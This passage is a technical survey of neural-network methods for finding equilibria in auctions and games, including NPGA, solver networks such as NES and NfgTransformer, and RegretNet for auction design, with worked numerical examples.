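NPGA can also get stuck if a network starts out bidding zero. A bidder who always bids zero never wins, so if small changes to the weights leave the bids at zero, every perturbed copy gets the same score and the estimated slope is zero. To avoid this, Bichler and colleagues first train each network to bid close to the bidder's true value.

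### Auctions of a single item

Economists have formulas for the equilibrium bids in many single-item auctions, so researchers can check learned bids against them. Heidekrüger and colleagues tried 12 first-price auctions with between two and ten bidders. With two risk-neutral bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 10, the learned bids typically differed from the equilibrium bids by 0.007. The 5,000 training steps took 0.31 seconds each, or about 26 minutes altogether.

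The match was much worse with ten bidders whose values followed a normal distribution with mean 15 and standard deviation 10. The typical error was still 1.9 after 20,000 steps. Yet against equilibrium opponents, the learned strategy earned only about 3% less than the equilibrium strategy would have. Most of the error was at low values, where a bidder facing nine rivals almost never wins. Her bid there barely affects her average payoff, so the network gets hardly any signal to learn from. An analyst can ignore such errors when predicting prices, but not when predicting what a low-value bidder will do.

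Bichler and colleagues also tested auctions in which no bidder knows what the item is worth. In one of them, three bidders compete for an item that has the same value to all of them, and each sees only an estimate between zero and twice the true value. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The winner tends to be the bidder who overestimates the value most, so every bidder should allow for this. In equilibrium, a bidder with an estimate of o bids 2o/(2 + o), or about 0.67 for an estimate of 1. The learned bids typically differed from this formula by 0.009. The networks' only information about how estimates relate to values came from the payoffs in the simulated auctions.

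### Two local bidders and one global bidder

Bichler and colleagues run their main experiments on the small spectrum sale that Parkes described. Each regional company, or local bidder, values its licence at between 0 and 1. The national company, or global bidder, values the pair at between 0 and 2.

Suppose the local bidders offer 0.6 and 0.7, and the global bidder offers 1.0. The local bidders win because their bids total 1.3, but the auction needs a rule for what they pay. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, each winner pays only what was needed to beat the global bidder, given the other local bid. These payments are 0.3 and 0.4, so the seller receives 0.7 and would rather sell to the global bidder for 1.0. Core-selecting rules prevent this by making the winners pay at least 1.0 in total. The nearest-zero rule splits the 1.0 as evenly as the bids allow, so each pays 0.5. The nearest-VCG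 rule keeps the payments as close as possible to the VCG payments, which gives 0.45 and 0.55.

Core-selecting rules give the local bidders an incentive to free-ride. If the second local bidder had offered 0.6 instead of 0.7, both would have paid 0.5 under the nearest-VCG rule, so she would have saved 0.05 and the other would have paid 0.05 more. When both bid low in this way, they sometimes lose to a global bidder who values the licences less than the two of them do together.

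Regional companies serve similar markets, so their values are probably related. In one version of the experiment, the local bidders have identical values half of the time and independent values otherwise. Economists had already derived the equilibrium of this version for four payment rules. The results below are averages over ten runs:

| Payment rule | Typical distance from equilibrium bid | Payoff lost against equilibrium opponents | Estimated payoff lost by not best-responding |
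|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-zero | 0.011 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| VCG | 0.008 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Nearest-VCG | 0.016 | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Nearest-bid | 0.021 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| First-price | no formula | no formula | 1.0% |

The nearest-bid rule chooses the core payments closest to the bids. Its distance from equilibrium averaged 0.021, with a standard deviation of 0.021, so some runs came much closer to equilibrium than others. The estimates in the last column are less precise than the figures in the column before it, because the program has to search for the best deviation. In a second version, where the local values were weighted averages of a shared and a private part, these estimates were between 0.8% and 1.3%.

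Heidekrüger and colleagues ran 5,000 training steps in under 70 minutes for each payment rule. After a few hundred steps, they could no longer measure any difference in payoff between the learned strategies and the known equilibria.

Bichler and colleagues then used NPGA to study how risk aversion changes the outcome under the nearest-VCG rule, a question that had no analytical answer. They raised each payoff to a power ρ, where ρ = 1 means a bidder cares only about her average payoff and smaller values mean she dislikes risk. The method needed no other change. Risk-averse local bidders would rather pay more than risk losing, so they free-ride less. Both the seller's revenue and the auction's efficiency rose. Correlation between the local bidders' values made almost no difference to efficiency.

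The size of the efficiency gain is less certain. Bichler and colleagues write that efficiency rose from about 84% with risk-neutral bidders to about 98% at ρ = 0.1. The 84% is probably a mistake, because the lowest value marked on their plot of these results is 96%, and they report about 97% for the risk-neutral auction in their supplement.

A simple calculation also suggests that 84% is too low. If efficiency is the share of the attainable value that the auction achieves, and the values are independent, the auction would reach 77% even if the global bidder won every time. Efficiency would fall to 84% only if the local bidders did very badly. The true improvement is probably one or two percentage points, so it is a much weaker argument for or against core-selecting auctions.

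### More items and more bidders

In auctions of several identical units, a network outputs one bid for each unit. Bichler and colleagues say that their networks came within 1% of equilibrium in 15 minutes in a first-price auction with four units and four bidders, but the estimated loss in their supplement is 7.2%. With two units and two bidders, it is 3.3%. In the VCG version with four units, the networks came within 1.5% but did not learn to bid on the fourth unit, because no bidder ever won all four during training and so a higher fourth bid never earned anything.

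Another result, which needs more caution, comes from a first-price auction in which two bidders competed for two identical units. Their values had a shared part and a private part. When the weight on the shared part was below 0.8, the networks bid about half of each value. Above 0.8, each network bid a small amount for one unit and nothing for the other, and the seller's revenue fell almost to zero. Bichler and colleagues interpret this as tacit collusion.

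As described, however, this outcome cannot be an equilibrium, because a bidder could offer slightly more than her rival's small bid on both units and win both for almost nothing. The networks may have got stuck because their last layer turns any negative output into a bid of zero. If the output for the second unit is far below zero, small changes to the weights do not affect the bid. A similar outcome can be a real equilibrium when all winners pay the highest losing bid. Each bidder can then bid high for one unit and zero for the other, and the price is zero. To win a second unit, a bidder would have to beat her rival's high bid, which would then set the price for both units.

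The largest combinatorial auction that Heidekrüger and colleagues studied has six items, four local bidders and two global ones. Each bidder wants two packages of items, some of which overlap, so each network outputs two bids. Under first-price rules, 5,000 steps took 81 minutes on one graphics processor, and the estimated gain from deviating was less than 1% of each bidder's payoff. Vitor Bosshard and colleagues had earlier used 54,384 processor-core hours on the same auction with a method that computes best responses value by value, but their result was more precise. For a bidder who already knows her values, the largest estimated gain from deviating was 0.0037 with their method and 0.0109 with NPGA.

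Training speed also depends on how quickly the simulator determines who wins and what they pay. Under the nearest-VCG rule, every simulated auction in this setting requires solving two optimisation problems. Heidekrüger and colleagues cut the batch from 262,144 auctions to 16,384 and halved the number of perturbations, but each step still took 275 seconds, so their 1,000 steps took about 76 hours.

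### Bidders who differ

When all bidders draw their values from the same distribution, they can share one network. Bichler and colleagues also prove that NPGA converges in these symmetric auctions, though only to a point where no bidder gains from a small change of strategy. In most real auctions, some bidders are larger than others or want different items. Each kind of bidder then needs its own network, and every network has to adapt while the others are changing.

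The auction with local and global bidders is a mild case of this. Under the core-selecting rules, the global bidder does best to bid her true value whatever the others do, so the difficult part is finding the strategy that the two local bidders share. *Learning Equilibria in Asymmetric Auction Games* extends NPGA to several interacting networks, each with an output for every package its bidder wants. The learned strategies came close to equilibrium in every tested model with a known solution. In larger auctions without a known solution, bidders had little to gain from deviating from the learned strategies.

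Some auctions have more than one equilibrium, and NPGA returns only the one that training happens to reach. *Learning to Bid*, an early working paper by Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues, tested a combinatorial auction with several equilibria, and the networks converged to the one that was best for the bidders. A seller who forecast revenue from that result alone would miss the other outcomes that the same rules allow.

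### Auctions and contests with several rounds

Parkes noted in 2021 that NPGA's auctions were all sealed-bid, with everyone bidding at the same time. When a seller instead offers several items one after another, bidders can learn from the earlier rounds. A low price in the first round, for example, suggests that the remaining rivals have low values. A strategy must therefore specify a first bid for every value, and a second bid for every combination of value and earlier result.

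Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, trained networks for such games with standard reinforcement learning. Each network outputs the mean m and the standard deviation s of a bell curve, and the program draws the bid b from that curve. The simplest of their algorithms, REINFORCE, estimates the slope with respect to the mean as the average of

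payoff × (b − m)/s²

Suppose the mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.10. A bid of 0.35 that wins and earns 0.4 contributes +2 to the average, and a bid of 0.25 that loses contributes nothing, so the mean moves up.

The formula closely resembles NPGA's. Both multiply random noise by the payoff that followed and divide by the variance, but NPGA adds the noise to the network's weights, while REINFORCE adds it to the bid. REINFORCE doesn't require the slope of the payoff, only the slopes of m and s with respect to the weights. Because m and s change smoothly with the weights, ordinary backpropagation works again. Pieroth and colleagues also used proximal policy optimisation, a more elaborate algorithm that limits how far the strategy can move in one update and trains a second network to estimate a player's expected payoff from each situation.

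The experiments covered sequential auctions, contests in which the losers of each round drop out, and price competition in which one firm moves first. For each game, the first test used a simple version with a known equilibrium, and the networks learned it. Later tests added correlated values, risk aversion and players who differ from one another, and the networks found approximate equilibria for versions that nobody had solved before. Training took between minutes and hours. A separate program estimated how much each player could still gain by deviating.

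In the sequential auctions, the networks also found equilibria in which bidders with identical value distributions follow different strategies. Analysts usually assume that such bidders behave alike, and using a single shared network for them would build in the same assumption.

### Strategies that randomise

An NPGA network always gives the same bid for the same value, but some games have no equilibrium of that kind. In the auction from Heymann and Mertikopoulos with values of 0 or 1, for example, a bidder with value 1 has to randomise.

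The bell curves in REINFORCE add randomness, but they have the wrong shape. In this equilibrium, bids become steadily more likely as they approach 1/2, and bids above 1/2 never occur.

A randomised policy network solves this by taking a random number as an extra input. If z is uniform between 0 and 1, a network that outputs

b = z/(1 + z)

produces exactly the equilibrium distribution of bids given earlier. When z is 0.5, for example, the bid is 1/3, and half of all bids should indeed be below 1/3. The network can learn other distributions in the same way, and the analyst does not have to choose a shape in advance.

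*Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (2022) combines such networks with slope estimates that, like NPGA's, need only simulated payoffs. Its authors believe it was the first method to handle general games with continuous actions, unrestricted randomisation and no gradient information. The usual alternative is to allow only a limited set of actions, such as bids in whole cents, which can make the solution less accurate. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2025) still take this approach in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games via Simultaneous Online Dual Averaging*, where they divide both values and bids into steps and learn a probability for each combination.

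## Networks that output an equilibrium for any payoff table

PSRO has to solve a new payoff table every time it adds strategies. Some learning algorithms for games with many rounds solve far more tables, because they keep one for every situation that can arise and each update changes the payoffs. Ordinary solvers can be slow, and it is hard to predict how long they will take or whether they will fail. An equilibrium solver network is trained once on many payoff tables, and then outputs an approximate equilibrium for a new table in a single forward pass.

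Such a network needs the payoffs as input, so it replaces the solver in EGTA but not the payoff model. The analyst still has to run the simulator to estimate the table. Given the three-rule table for the two-bidder auction, even a perfect network could only return a mixture of those three rules. Errors in the estimates also affect the result, as they do with any other solver. If payoffs are off by up to ε, the true regret can exceed the estimated regret by up to 2ε.

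### Training on unsolved games

A network can learn from solved games. *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) describes this approach for language models. Each prompt describes a game with random payoffs, and the correct answer is a single action drawn from the game's computed Nash equilibrium, so an action with a probability of 0.7 is the answer about 70% of the time. This requires a solver that can label every training game. It also requires a consistent choice when games have several equilibria. A network that learns one equilibrium from some games and another from very similar games may output a strategy between the two, which need not be an equilibrium.

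Most researchers avoid the labels by using regret. The program has the whole payoff table, so it can calculate exactly how much each player could gain by switching from any strategies the network proposes. A basic version of the training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of random payoff tables.
2. Feed them to the network, which outputs a mixed strategy for each player.
3. Calculate each player's regret from the table.
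4. Change the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers regret, and start again with new tables.

Ordinary backpropagation works for payoff tables, unlike for the first-price auction, because a player's expected payoff changes smoothly with the probabilities of her strategies. In matching pennies, the first player wins 1 from the second if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the first player shows heads with probability p > 1/2 and the second shows heads and tails with equal probability, the second could gain 2p − 1 by always showing tails. This gain has slope 2 in p, so training to reduce it lowers p towards 1/2.

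Networks have been trained on random games since at least 2009, when Spiliopoulos, in *Neural networks as a learning paradigm for general normal form games*, had them learn from games with random payoffs against randomly selected opponents. Newer networks differ mainly in which equilibrium they compute and how they process the payoff table.

### Choosing one correlated equilibrium

Marris, Gemp and colleagues (2022) introduced the Neural Equilibrium Solver (NES) in *Turbocharging Solution Concepts*. It is designed to find correlated equilibria, in which players can coordinate through a trusted signal.

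Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing, and each can yield or go. If both yield, each earns 6. If only one goes, she earns 7 and the other earns 2. If both go, they crash and each earns 0. In the Nash equilibrium where both randomise, each yields with probability 2/3 and earns about 4.67 on average.

Now suppose a signal picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both yield, only the first driver goes, or only the second goes. Each driver learns only her own instruction. A driver told to go knows that the other will yield, so she earns 7 by obeying and would earn 6 by yielding. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or go, so she earns 4 on average by obeying and would earn 3.5 by going. Both therefore obey, and each earns 5 on average.

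A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of recommended actions in which no player gains by disobeying her recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player must decide whether to follow her recommendation before hearing it, so fewer deviations are possible and more distributions qualify. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent. Without the independence requirement, the equilibrium conditions are linear in the probabilities, which makes correlated equilibria much easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

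A game can have infinitely many equilibria, so NES needs a rule for choosing one. Marris and colleagues combine two main criteria, total payoff (welfare) and closeness to a target distribution, often the uniform one. Several equilibria can tie on welfare, but closeness to the target always picks a single one.

The choice of equilibrium can greatly affect the players' payoffs. At the crossing, in the correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare, both drivers yield half the time and each goes alone a quarter of the time, so each earns 5.25 on average. In the correlated equilibrium closest to the uniform distribution, they crash about 15% of the time and each earns only 4.22 on average.

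NES does not output these probabilities directly. It outputs a penalty α for each deviation, and a formula converts the penalties into probabilities. With a uniform target and no weight on welfare, the probability of a combination of actions a is proportional to

exp( − Σ α(d) × gain(d, a) )

Here gain(d, a) is what a player would gain from deviation d if the signal picked a, and the sum covers every deviation by every player. Completely random recommendations fail at the crossing only because a driver told to go would rather yield. Yielding instead lowers her payoff by 1 if the other driver yields and raises it by 2 if the other goes. With a penalty of α on this deviation for both drivers, the weights are 1 for both yielding, e^α for each outcome where only one goes, and e^(−4α) for a crash. At α ≈ 0.139, crashes are just rare enough that a driver told to go is willing to obey.

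During training, the penalty on a deviation goes up if the deviation still gains more than the allowed amount and down if it gains less. This update requires only the payoff table and the current penalties, not the solution. There are also far fewer penalties than probabilities. In a game with three players and 16 strategies each, a coarse correlated equilibrium assigns a probability to each of the 4,096 combinations of actions but needs only 48 penalties.

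### Symmetry and accuracy

The order in which an analyst lists strategies has no effect on the game. Marris and colleagues build this symmetry into NES with layers that treat every position in the table alike. Each layer combines each entry with summaries of its row, its column and the whole table, such as averages and maximums. If the analyst reorders the input, the output changes order in the same way, a property called equivariance. An 8×8 game has about 3.25 billion equivalent versions with the strategies or players in a different order, and training on one has the same effect as training on all of them.

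NES also shifts and rescales each player's payoffs to a standard mean and spread, since this leaves the equilibria unchanged. When Marris and colleagues removed this step and drew the training payoffs in a simpler way, accuracy fell significantly.

They trained a separate network for each of five table sizes and tested each on 128 new random games. The first two columns of results show how much the players could gain by deviating, added over both players, when payoffs have a variance of 1. The last column is the share of probability that would have to move to match the exact solution:

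| Table size | Gain under NES | Gain under uniform play | Distance from exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.027 | 1.10 | 0.012 |
| 8×8 | 0.016 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| 16×16 | 0.017 | 0.89 | 0.003 |
| 32×32 | 0.022 | 0.74 | unknown |
| 64×64 | 0.029 | 0.59 | unknown |

The last two distances are unknown because the conventional solver failed on every game of those sizes. On 8×8 games, the conventional solver took about 0.05 seconds per game, while the network solved 4,096 games in 0.0025 seconds. NES did worse on some classes of game from economics and computer science, and the conventional solver also tended to do poorly on those classes.

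The main obstacle to larger games is the size of the payoff table. With three players and 64 strategies each, the network would have to take 786,432 payoffs as input and store several layers of a similar size.

Another problem for auctions is that NES finds correlated equilibria, and a sealed-bid auction does not normally include a mediator who tells bidders what to bid. The lack of a mediator wouldn't matter in a two-player game where the payoffs always add up to the same total, because each player's part of a coarse correlated equilibrium is then also her part of a Nash equilibrium. But bidders' payoffs don't have a fixed total.

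### Nash equilibria and unfinished tables

*NfgTransformer* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to find Nash equilibria directly by reducing the largest regret of any player. The network represents each strategy as a list of numbers, all initially zero, and updates the lists over several rounds. In each round, it updates a strategy's list using the payoffs the strategy earns against every combination of opponents' strategies, and then using the lists of the other strategies. The network learns how much weight to give each of these, a technique called attention. A final step turns the lists into probabilities.

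In random two-player games with 16 strategies each, the best version reached an average regret of 0.024. The NES architecture reached 0.083 when Liu and colleagues trained it on the same task, and a plain network with no built-in symmetry reached 0.39. With three players and 16 strategies each, the figures were 0.030, 0.114 and 0.138, respectively. Adding rounds reduced regret much more than lengthening the lists did. In the 16×16 games, going from two rounds to eight cut regret from 0.209 to 0.031.

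Liu and colleagues also looked at how a simplified network solved a game of price competition. In the first round, the network gave equal weight to all of a strategy's payoffs. In the second, it gave most weight to the payoff against the opponent's best response, although nobody had programmed it to look for best responses.

The same design can handle tables that are only partly simulated, because it can ignore the empty cells. Liu and colleagues tested this on two-player contests in which a few hidden numbers per strategy determined who was likely to win. In the simplest version, the network was given the payoffs for 10% of the pairings and predicted the rest almost perfectly, with about a tenth of the error of the next-best method. It was acting as a payoff model in this test, and could fill the gaps only because the payoffs followed a pattern and it had trained on complete tables from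 the same family of contests.

A solver network can also perform step 2 of PSRO, solving the current table. If the number of weights does not depend on the number of strategies, the same network can keep working as the table grows. *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?* (Duan, Ma and Deng, 2023) cites a 2021 example in which Xidong Feng and colleagues trained a Nash solver on the tables that PSRO produced.

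This saves little time when the simulator is slow. A single run of the supply-chain game mentioned earlier took seven processor-hours, compared with 0.05 seconds to solve a small table. Solver networks are more useful when payoffs are quick to compute and there are many tables, as in the algorithms that keep a table for every situation. Marris and colleagues also suggest using them to design incentives, since the slope of the output shows how a change in payoffs would change behaviour.

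### Two networks trained against each other

In *Deep Learning Across Games*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) trained such networks for a different reason. They wanted to know whether players could learn equilibrium behaviour from a long series of different games. Economists often explain equilibrium as the result of playing the same game many times, but people rarely face exactly the same game twice.

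One network was trained to play the rows of a payoff table and another to play the columns. In each of about 8.4 million steps, both networks received both players' payoffs for 128 new random games and chose a mixed strategy for each game. Each network then adjusted its weights to reduce its own regret, with the other's strategies held fixed. The networks received about a billion games in total, and the chance of getting the same one twice was practically zero.

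Condorelli and Furlan found that the networks did not settle down if they simply maximised their payoffs. In matching pennies, if the opponent shows heads slightly more than half the time, the best response is to show heads every time, and the slope of the payoff stays the same all the way there. Each network therefore tends to overshoot, and the two can chase each other in circles. To prevent this, Condorelli and Furlan used the square of regret. Its slope is

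slope of R² = −2R × slope of payoff

where R is regret. The direction is the same as for maximising the payoff, but the steps shrink as regret approaches zero.

They tested the trained networks on about 131,000 new games of each size. For each game, they took the larger of the two players' regrets as a share of that player's payoff range:

| Game size | Average regret | Average in games with only a mixed equilibrium | Regret in 99% of games | Average if both play at random |
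|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.001 | 0.007 | up to 0.016 | 0.259 |
| 3×3 | 0.012 | 0.034 | up to 0.144 | 0.213 |

The networks were least accurate when the only equilibrium was mixed. In matching pennies, for example, the trained network showed one side with probability 0.51 instead of 0.50. A program can find a pure equilibrium just by comparing payoffs, but for a mixed one it has to find probabilities that make each player indifferent between several actions.

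Accuracy fell further in larger games. An earlier version of the paper includes separate networks for 4×4 and 5×5 games, each trained on about 4.3 billion games. The distance to the nearest Nash equilibrium, meaning the share of probability that one of the players would have to move to match it, averaged 0.12 in 4×4 games and 0.16 in 5×5 games. Condorelli and Furlan extrapolated their learning curves and estimated that the 3×3 networks might need 380 billion more training steps to match the accuracy of the 2×2 networks.

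Condorelli and Furlan's *Deep Learning Across Games (online resource)* lets anyone enter a 2×2 or 3×3 game and see the strategies the two networks choose.

### Which equilibrium the networks choose

About an eighth of the random 2×2 games and a fifth of the 3×3 games had several equilibria. In almost all of these 2×2 games, the networks chose the risk-dominant equilibrium, a concept from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a 2×2 game with two pure equilibria, we can find it by taking each equilibrium and multiplying the amounts each player would lose by being the only one to leave it. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

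Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 4. Hunting hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and hunting stag alone earns nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. A hunter who alone leaves the stag equilibrium loses 1, so the product of the two hunters' losses is 1. A hunter who alone leaves the hare equilibrium loses 3, so the product is 9. Hare is therefore risk-dominant, although both hunters would be better off with stag. Hare is safer for a hunter who has no idea what the other will do, because stag earns more on average only if the other hunts stag more than three quarters of the time.

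This may explain the networks' preference. Early in training, each opponent still plays almost at random, and against a random opponent hare earns 3 on average while stag earns 2. But the preference is weaker in larger games. In 3×3 games with several equilibria, the networks chose the risk-dominant one only 76% of the time.

An analyst who uses such a network as a solver gets one equilibrium and no warning that there are others. In the auction table, both bidders bidding 0.4v is one equilibrium, and both bidding 0.6v is another. A bidder who switches from 0.4v to 0.6v in the first loses 0.0296, while one who switches from 0.6v to 0.4v in the second loses nothing, so the first is risk-dominant. A network that selects risk-dominant equilibria would lead the analyst to underestimate the seller's revenue by 20%.

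### What symmetric networks cannot output

Condorelli and Furlan's networks had no built-in symmetry, but they learned most of it from the training games. In the earlier version of the paper, reordering the actions changed their strategies by an average of 0.004 in 2×2 games and 0.033 in 3×3 games. NES and NfgTransformer guarantee exact symmetry.

Duan and colleagues prove that a symmetric network's performance on the training games more reliably predicts its performance on new games from the same source, because such a network can represent fewer functions. They also prove that if every ordering of a game is equally likely, averaging a network's answers over all orderings never raises the expected regret of a correlated equilibrium. For Nash equilibria, the proof needs further conditions, because an average of two Nash equilibria may not be a Nash equilibrium.

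The guarantee also puts some equilibria out of reach. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. Swapping the labels A and B for both players leaves the table unchanged, so the network must give the same output. But symmetry also requires the output to swap along with the labels. If a player chooses A with probability p, then p must equal 1 − p, so p is 1/2. The network can therefore output only the mixed equilibrium, in which the players match half the time and earn an average of 0.5 instead of 1. With ten actions, two players would match only 10% of the time, and three players would all match only 1% of the time.

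A symmetric network for correlated equilibria doesn't have this problem. It can recommend A to both players half the time and B to both players the rest of the time, so they always match. Duan and colleagues prove that symmetry never reduces the welfare such networks can reach.

For Nash equilibria, the loss can be almost total. Duan and colleagues add a third action, C, to the matching game. It earns 0.5 + ε against A or B and ε against another C, while A and B earn nothing against C. If ε is 0.01, it is still an equilibrium for both players to choose A, and each earns 1. But mixing equally between A and B is no longer an equilibrium, because C earns 0.51 against that mixture and A or B earns only 0.50. The only exact equilibrium a symmetric network can output is for both to play C, which earns each player 0.01. In practice, a network trained on regret might return the mixture of A and B,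 because that mixture has a regret of only 0.01 and most networks make larger errors.

Exact ties like these almost never occur in random tables, but they are common in games that people care about, such as choosing a technical standard or which side of the road to drive on. Removing the symmetry from the network doesn't necessarily help. Condorelli and Furlan's plain networks also output mixed strategies in games with several equilibria when the game was symmetric or nearly so, and their regret was higher near the points where they switched from one equilibrium to another. A better solution is to give the network an extra input that breaks the tie. NES accepts a target distribution, so an analyst who wants the equilibrium where both play A can ask for the one closest to that outcome.

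### Learning where to start and when to change solvers

Marris and colleagues also suggested starting an ordinary solver from a network's output, so that the solver can correct the network's errors. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Solver at the Right Time*, develop this idea for two-player games. One network sets the starting strategies. A second, the controller, selects one of seven standard solvers, including fictitious play and several gradient methods, and can switch to another during the search.

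The controller makes a decision after every ten payoff calculations. It receives a description of the game and signs of the search's progress, such as how far the strategies have moved recently and whether they keep reversing direction. It doesn't receive the current regret. Each solver keeps its memory while another runs, so it can resume where it left off. In one 5×5 game, a gradient method began to oscillate, and switching to fictitious play after 20 calculations cut the average regret over the whole search by 69%.

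Sun and colleagues then tuned the starting points to this controller. They made small random changes to each start, measured how well the controller did from the changed starts, and trained the first network to move its starts towards the better ones. This cut the initial regret, added over both players, from 0.297 to 0.026 in 3×3 games and from 0.352 to 0.075 in 5×5 games.

The main test used 1,024 new games of each size and measured average regret over the first 200 payoff calculations. The table shows the reduction compared with the original starting points and a single gradient method:

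| Method | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved start, one solver | 26.3% | 20.8% | 23.2% |
| Original start, switching solvers | 22.8% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| NfgTransformer start, switching solvers | 36.2% | 21.9% | 21.6% |
| Improved start, switching solvers | 43.8% | 26.5% | 32.6% |

A better starting point and a better choice of solver helped with different games. In a separate comparison, Sun and colleagues looked at the 5% of games that were hardest for the original method. Starting from NfgTransformer's answer but keeping one solver cut average regret on these games by only 2% to 9%, while switching solvers from the original starting point cut it by roughly 20% to 25%. The controller also did 12% to 15% better than a version that picked one solver for each game and kept it. The controller rarely needs many switches, because most of the possible gain comes from choosing the right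 solver at the start and switching once at the right time.

These percentages measure how quickly regret falls during the search, not how low it is at the end. Most of the benefit of the improved start comes in the first 20 calculations. A controller trained for larger games reached very low regret in them less often than extragradient, one of the seven solvers, did alone. The percentages also leave out the time the controller takes to make decisions. That time can cancel the savings when the payoff table is already in memory and each calculation is quick.

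## Learning auction and contest rules without modelling the game

The methods so far take the rules of a game as given and look for strategies. A seller instead chooses the rules, and wants the ones that will earn her the most once bidders have adapted to them.

The designer could compute an equilibrium for every mechanism, or set of rules, that she considers, but this soon takes a lot of computing time. NPGA took about 26 minutes to train on one simple two-bidder auction, so testing 1,000 sets of rules at that speed would take 18 days. Some researchers therefore search only among rules that make honesty the best strategy, so they know in advance how bidders will behave. Others train a network to predict the result of each set of rules, or work out how a small change in the rules would shift the equilibrium.

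### Auctions that reward honest bids

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 0.9 and her rival bids 0.6. Any bid above 0.6 wins the item for 0.6, and any lower bid loses. Her bid affects only whether she buys at that price, so bidding her true value is optimal whatever her rival bids. An auction with this property is called strategyproof.

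Roger Myerson derived the most profitable auction of a single item in 1981. For two bidders with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5. It earns the seller 5/12 on average, compared with 1/3 without the minimum.

Selling two items is much harder, even to one buyer. If she values each item between 0 and 1 and the pair at the sum, selling the items separately earns at most 0.5 on average, at a price of 0.5 each. Selling only the pair, for about 0.816, earns 0.544. The best mechanism offers either item for 0.667 or both for 0.862, and earns 0.549. For two items and two bidders, nobody has found a formula for the best mechanism, according to *Differentiable Economics*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*.

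### How RegretNet learns an auction

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2024) uses neural networks to search for such mechanisms. Its method, RegretNet, represents an auction as two networks that both receive all the bids.

The allocation network gives each item a score for every bidder and one for leaving it unsold, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of what she says her allocation is worth. Because the fraction is never above 1, an honest bidder never pays more than her expected value. If she reports a value of 0.9 for an item, wins it with probability 0.7 and has a payment fraction of 0.8, she pays 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 on average.

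If the networks learned only to maximise revenue from honest bids, they would set every payment fraction to 1. With one item and two bidders, that produces a first-price auction, which would earn 2/3 on average if everyone bid honestly. But bidders in a first-price auction would not bid honestly, so the training also has to measure how much they could gain by lying:

regretᵢ = average of [ max over v′ of uᵢ(vᵢ; v′, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ]

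Here uᵢ(vᵢ; v′, v₋ᵢ) is the payoff of a bidder with true value vᵢ who reports v′ while the others report v₋ᵢ. The maximum is inside the average, so the bidder can choose a different lie for every set of rival bids. This makes the regret ex post, and stricter than the ex ante regret used for bidding strategies. In the first-price auction, when bidders honestly report values of 0.9 and 0.6, the winner earns nothing but could have gained almost 0.3 by reporting slightly more than 0.6. Averaged over all values, each bidder's regret is 1/6 in the first-price auction and zero in the second-price auction.

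Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of 128 sets of values and treat them as honest bids.
2. For each bidder in each set, start with a false report and improve it in 25 small steps that follow the slope of her payoff.
3. Calculate the revenue from the honest bids, and the regret from the false reports.
4. Adjust both networks' weights to reduce the training objective.

Ordinary gradients failed for bidders in a first-price auction, but they work here because RegretNet's allocation probabilities change smoothly with the bids, without a jump between losing and winning. The program also doesn't need a simulator, because the networks define the auction and a bidder's payoff is her value minus her payment.

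The training objective is

−revenue + Σ λᵢ regretᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σ regretᵢ)²

where λᵢ is the penalty on bidder i's regret and ρ sets an additional penalty on total regret. Suppose ρ = 1. With every λᵢ at zero, the first-price auction scores −0.61 and the second-price auction −0.33, so the first-price auction looks better. But the program raises λᵢ for as long as regret remains, and once the penalties pass 5/6, the second-price auction has the lower score. Training therefore concentrates on revenue at first and on honesty later.

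Dütting and colleagues compared RegretNet with five auctions whose optimal rules economists had already derived. In each, a single buyer faces two items:

| Buyer's values | Optimal revenue | RegretNet revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Each between 0 and 1, wants both items | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| One between 4 and 16, one between 4 and 7, wants both | 9.781 | 9.734 |
| Spread evenly over a triangle, wants both | 0.388 | 0.392 |
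| Each between 0 and 1, wants only one item | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Each between 2 and 3, wants only one item | 2.137 | 2.137 |

The measured regret was below 0.001 in all five, although the search for false reports can miss the best one. Two of the revenues are above the optimum. Dütting and colleagues attribute this to the small remaining regret, since a mechanism that isn't quite strategyproof can charge a little more. Chance could also explain the excess. In the first auction, an average over the 10,000 test cases has a standard error of about 0.004, the same size as the excess.

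These single-buyer tests leave out competition, the hardest part of auction design. For two bidders and two items, RegretNet earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best earlier mechanism in the comparison. It also learned auctions with five bidders and ten items in less than 13 hours. The older approach divides values into steps and solves one large linear program. For two bidders and three items, with only five steps per value, solving the program took 69 hours and left a regret of 0.019. RegretNet took about nine hours and again had a regret below 0.001.

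### Menus that make lying pointless

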